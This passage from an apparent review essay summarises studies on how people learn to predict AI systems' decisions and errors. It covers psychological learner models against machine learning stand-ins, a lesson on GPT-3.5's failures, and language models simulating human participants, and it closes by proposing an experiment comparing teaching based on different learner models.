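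*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), by an independent team, compared psychological models with machine learning stand-ins more directly. First, 20 students thought aloud while predicting an AI system's decisions from tables of five attributes, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. The team then turned the students' strategies into models with imperfect memory. In one, a person recalls similar past cases, as in exemplar-based reasoning. In another, the person adds up scores for how much each attribute counted for or against a decision.

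They then collected predictions from 335 people and fitted the models to each person's answers. The next table shows the typical probability each kind of model assigned to a person's actual answer, calculated from the reported likelihoods.

| What people learned from | Psychological models | Best machine learning stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 56% |
| How much each attribute counted | 68% | 55% |
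| How much, and in which direction | 73% | 65% |

The psychological models had an advantage because the researchers fitted their parameters to people's answers. The stand-ins learned from the AI system's decisions, and people's answers only helped to tune their settings. In the last row, a small neural network scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes adjustable parameters (21.3 versus 25.7, lower is better).

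The fitted strategies also show a problem that a neural network wouldn't reveal. When people could see how much each attribute counted, a model that ignored this information fit best in 22 to 35 percent of sessions. Clearer scores wouldn't help someone who isn't using them. But Bin Rawshan and colleagues didn't use their models to choose explanations for new people either.

### Current language models

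Chatbots make predicting AI mistakes more pressing, but researchers have taught people about chatbots' mistakes without a learner model. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people a lesson using written descriptions of where GPT-3.5, by then an old language model, did well and badly. Before and after the lesson, participants said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures (p = .0009). The study had no control group and used the same questions both times. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64 to 12 percent, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit. The researchers might have foreseen this with a learner model that represented this kind of overgeneralization.

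Language models can also stand in for people. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five human studies of explanations to 14 models that can process images, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The rank correlation between the models' results and people's averaged .65. In the study closest to teaching, people had learned best from explanations of what would change a prediction, next best from causal explanations, and worst without either. Eight of the 14 models reproduced this order.

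With only three kinds of explanation, a random ranking would match one time in six, so the agreement is well above chance. But the models ranked types of explanation, whereas a teaching program has to choose between examples of the same type, where the differences are usually smaller. Kenny and colleagues warn that rankings become unreliable when differences between conditions are small, and that agreement doesn't show that people and models reason alike.

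### Better models and better teaching

The driving study compared teaching based on different learner models, and teaching based on the best approximate learner worked better than teaching based on the exact one, although that result is fragile. None of these explanation studies compares teaching based on different models. Yang and colleagues varied how helpful the examples were according to a single learner model, which tests only that model's ratings. The 2022 study and *CoAX* compared several models, but only by how well they predicted people's answers.

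The 2022 psychological model would make the missing experiment fairly easy. A program could generate many maps for each picture and use the model to pick the one most likely to lead people to the classifier's label. A second program could pick maps the same way but use a neural network to simulate the learner. If the psychological model matches people better than the network does, people who see the maps picked with it should predict the classifier's labels more accurately, especially when the classifier is wrong.
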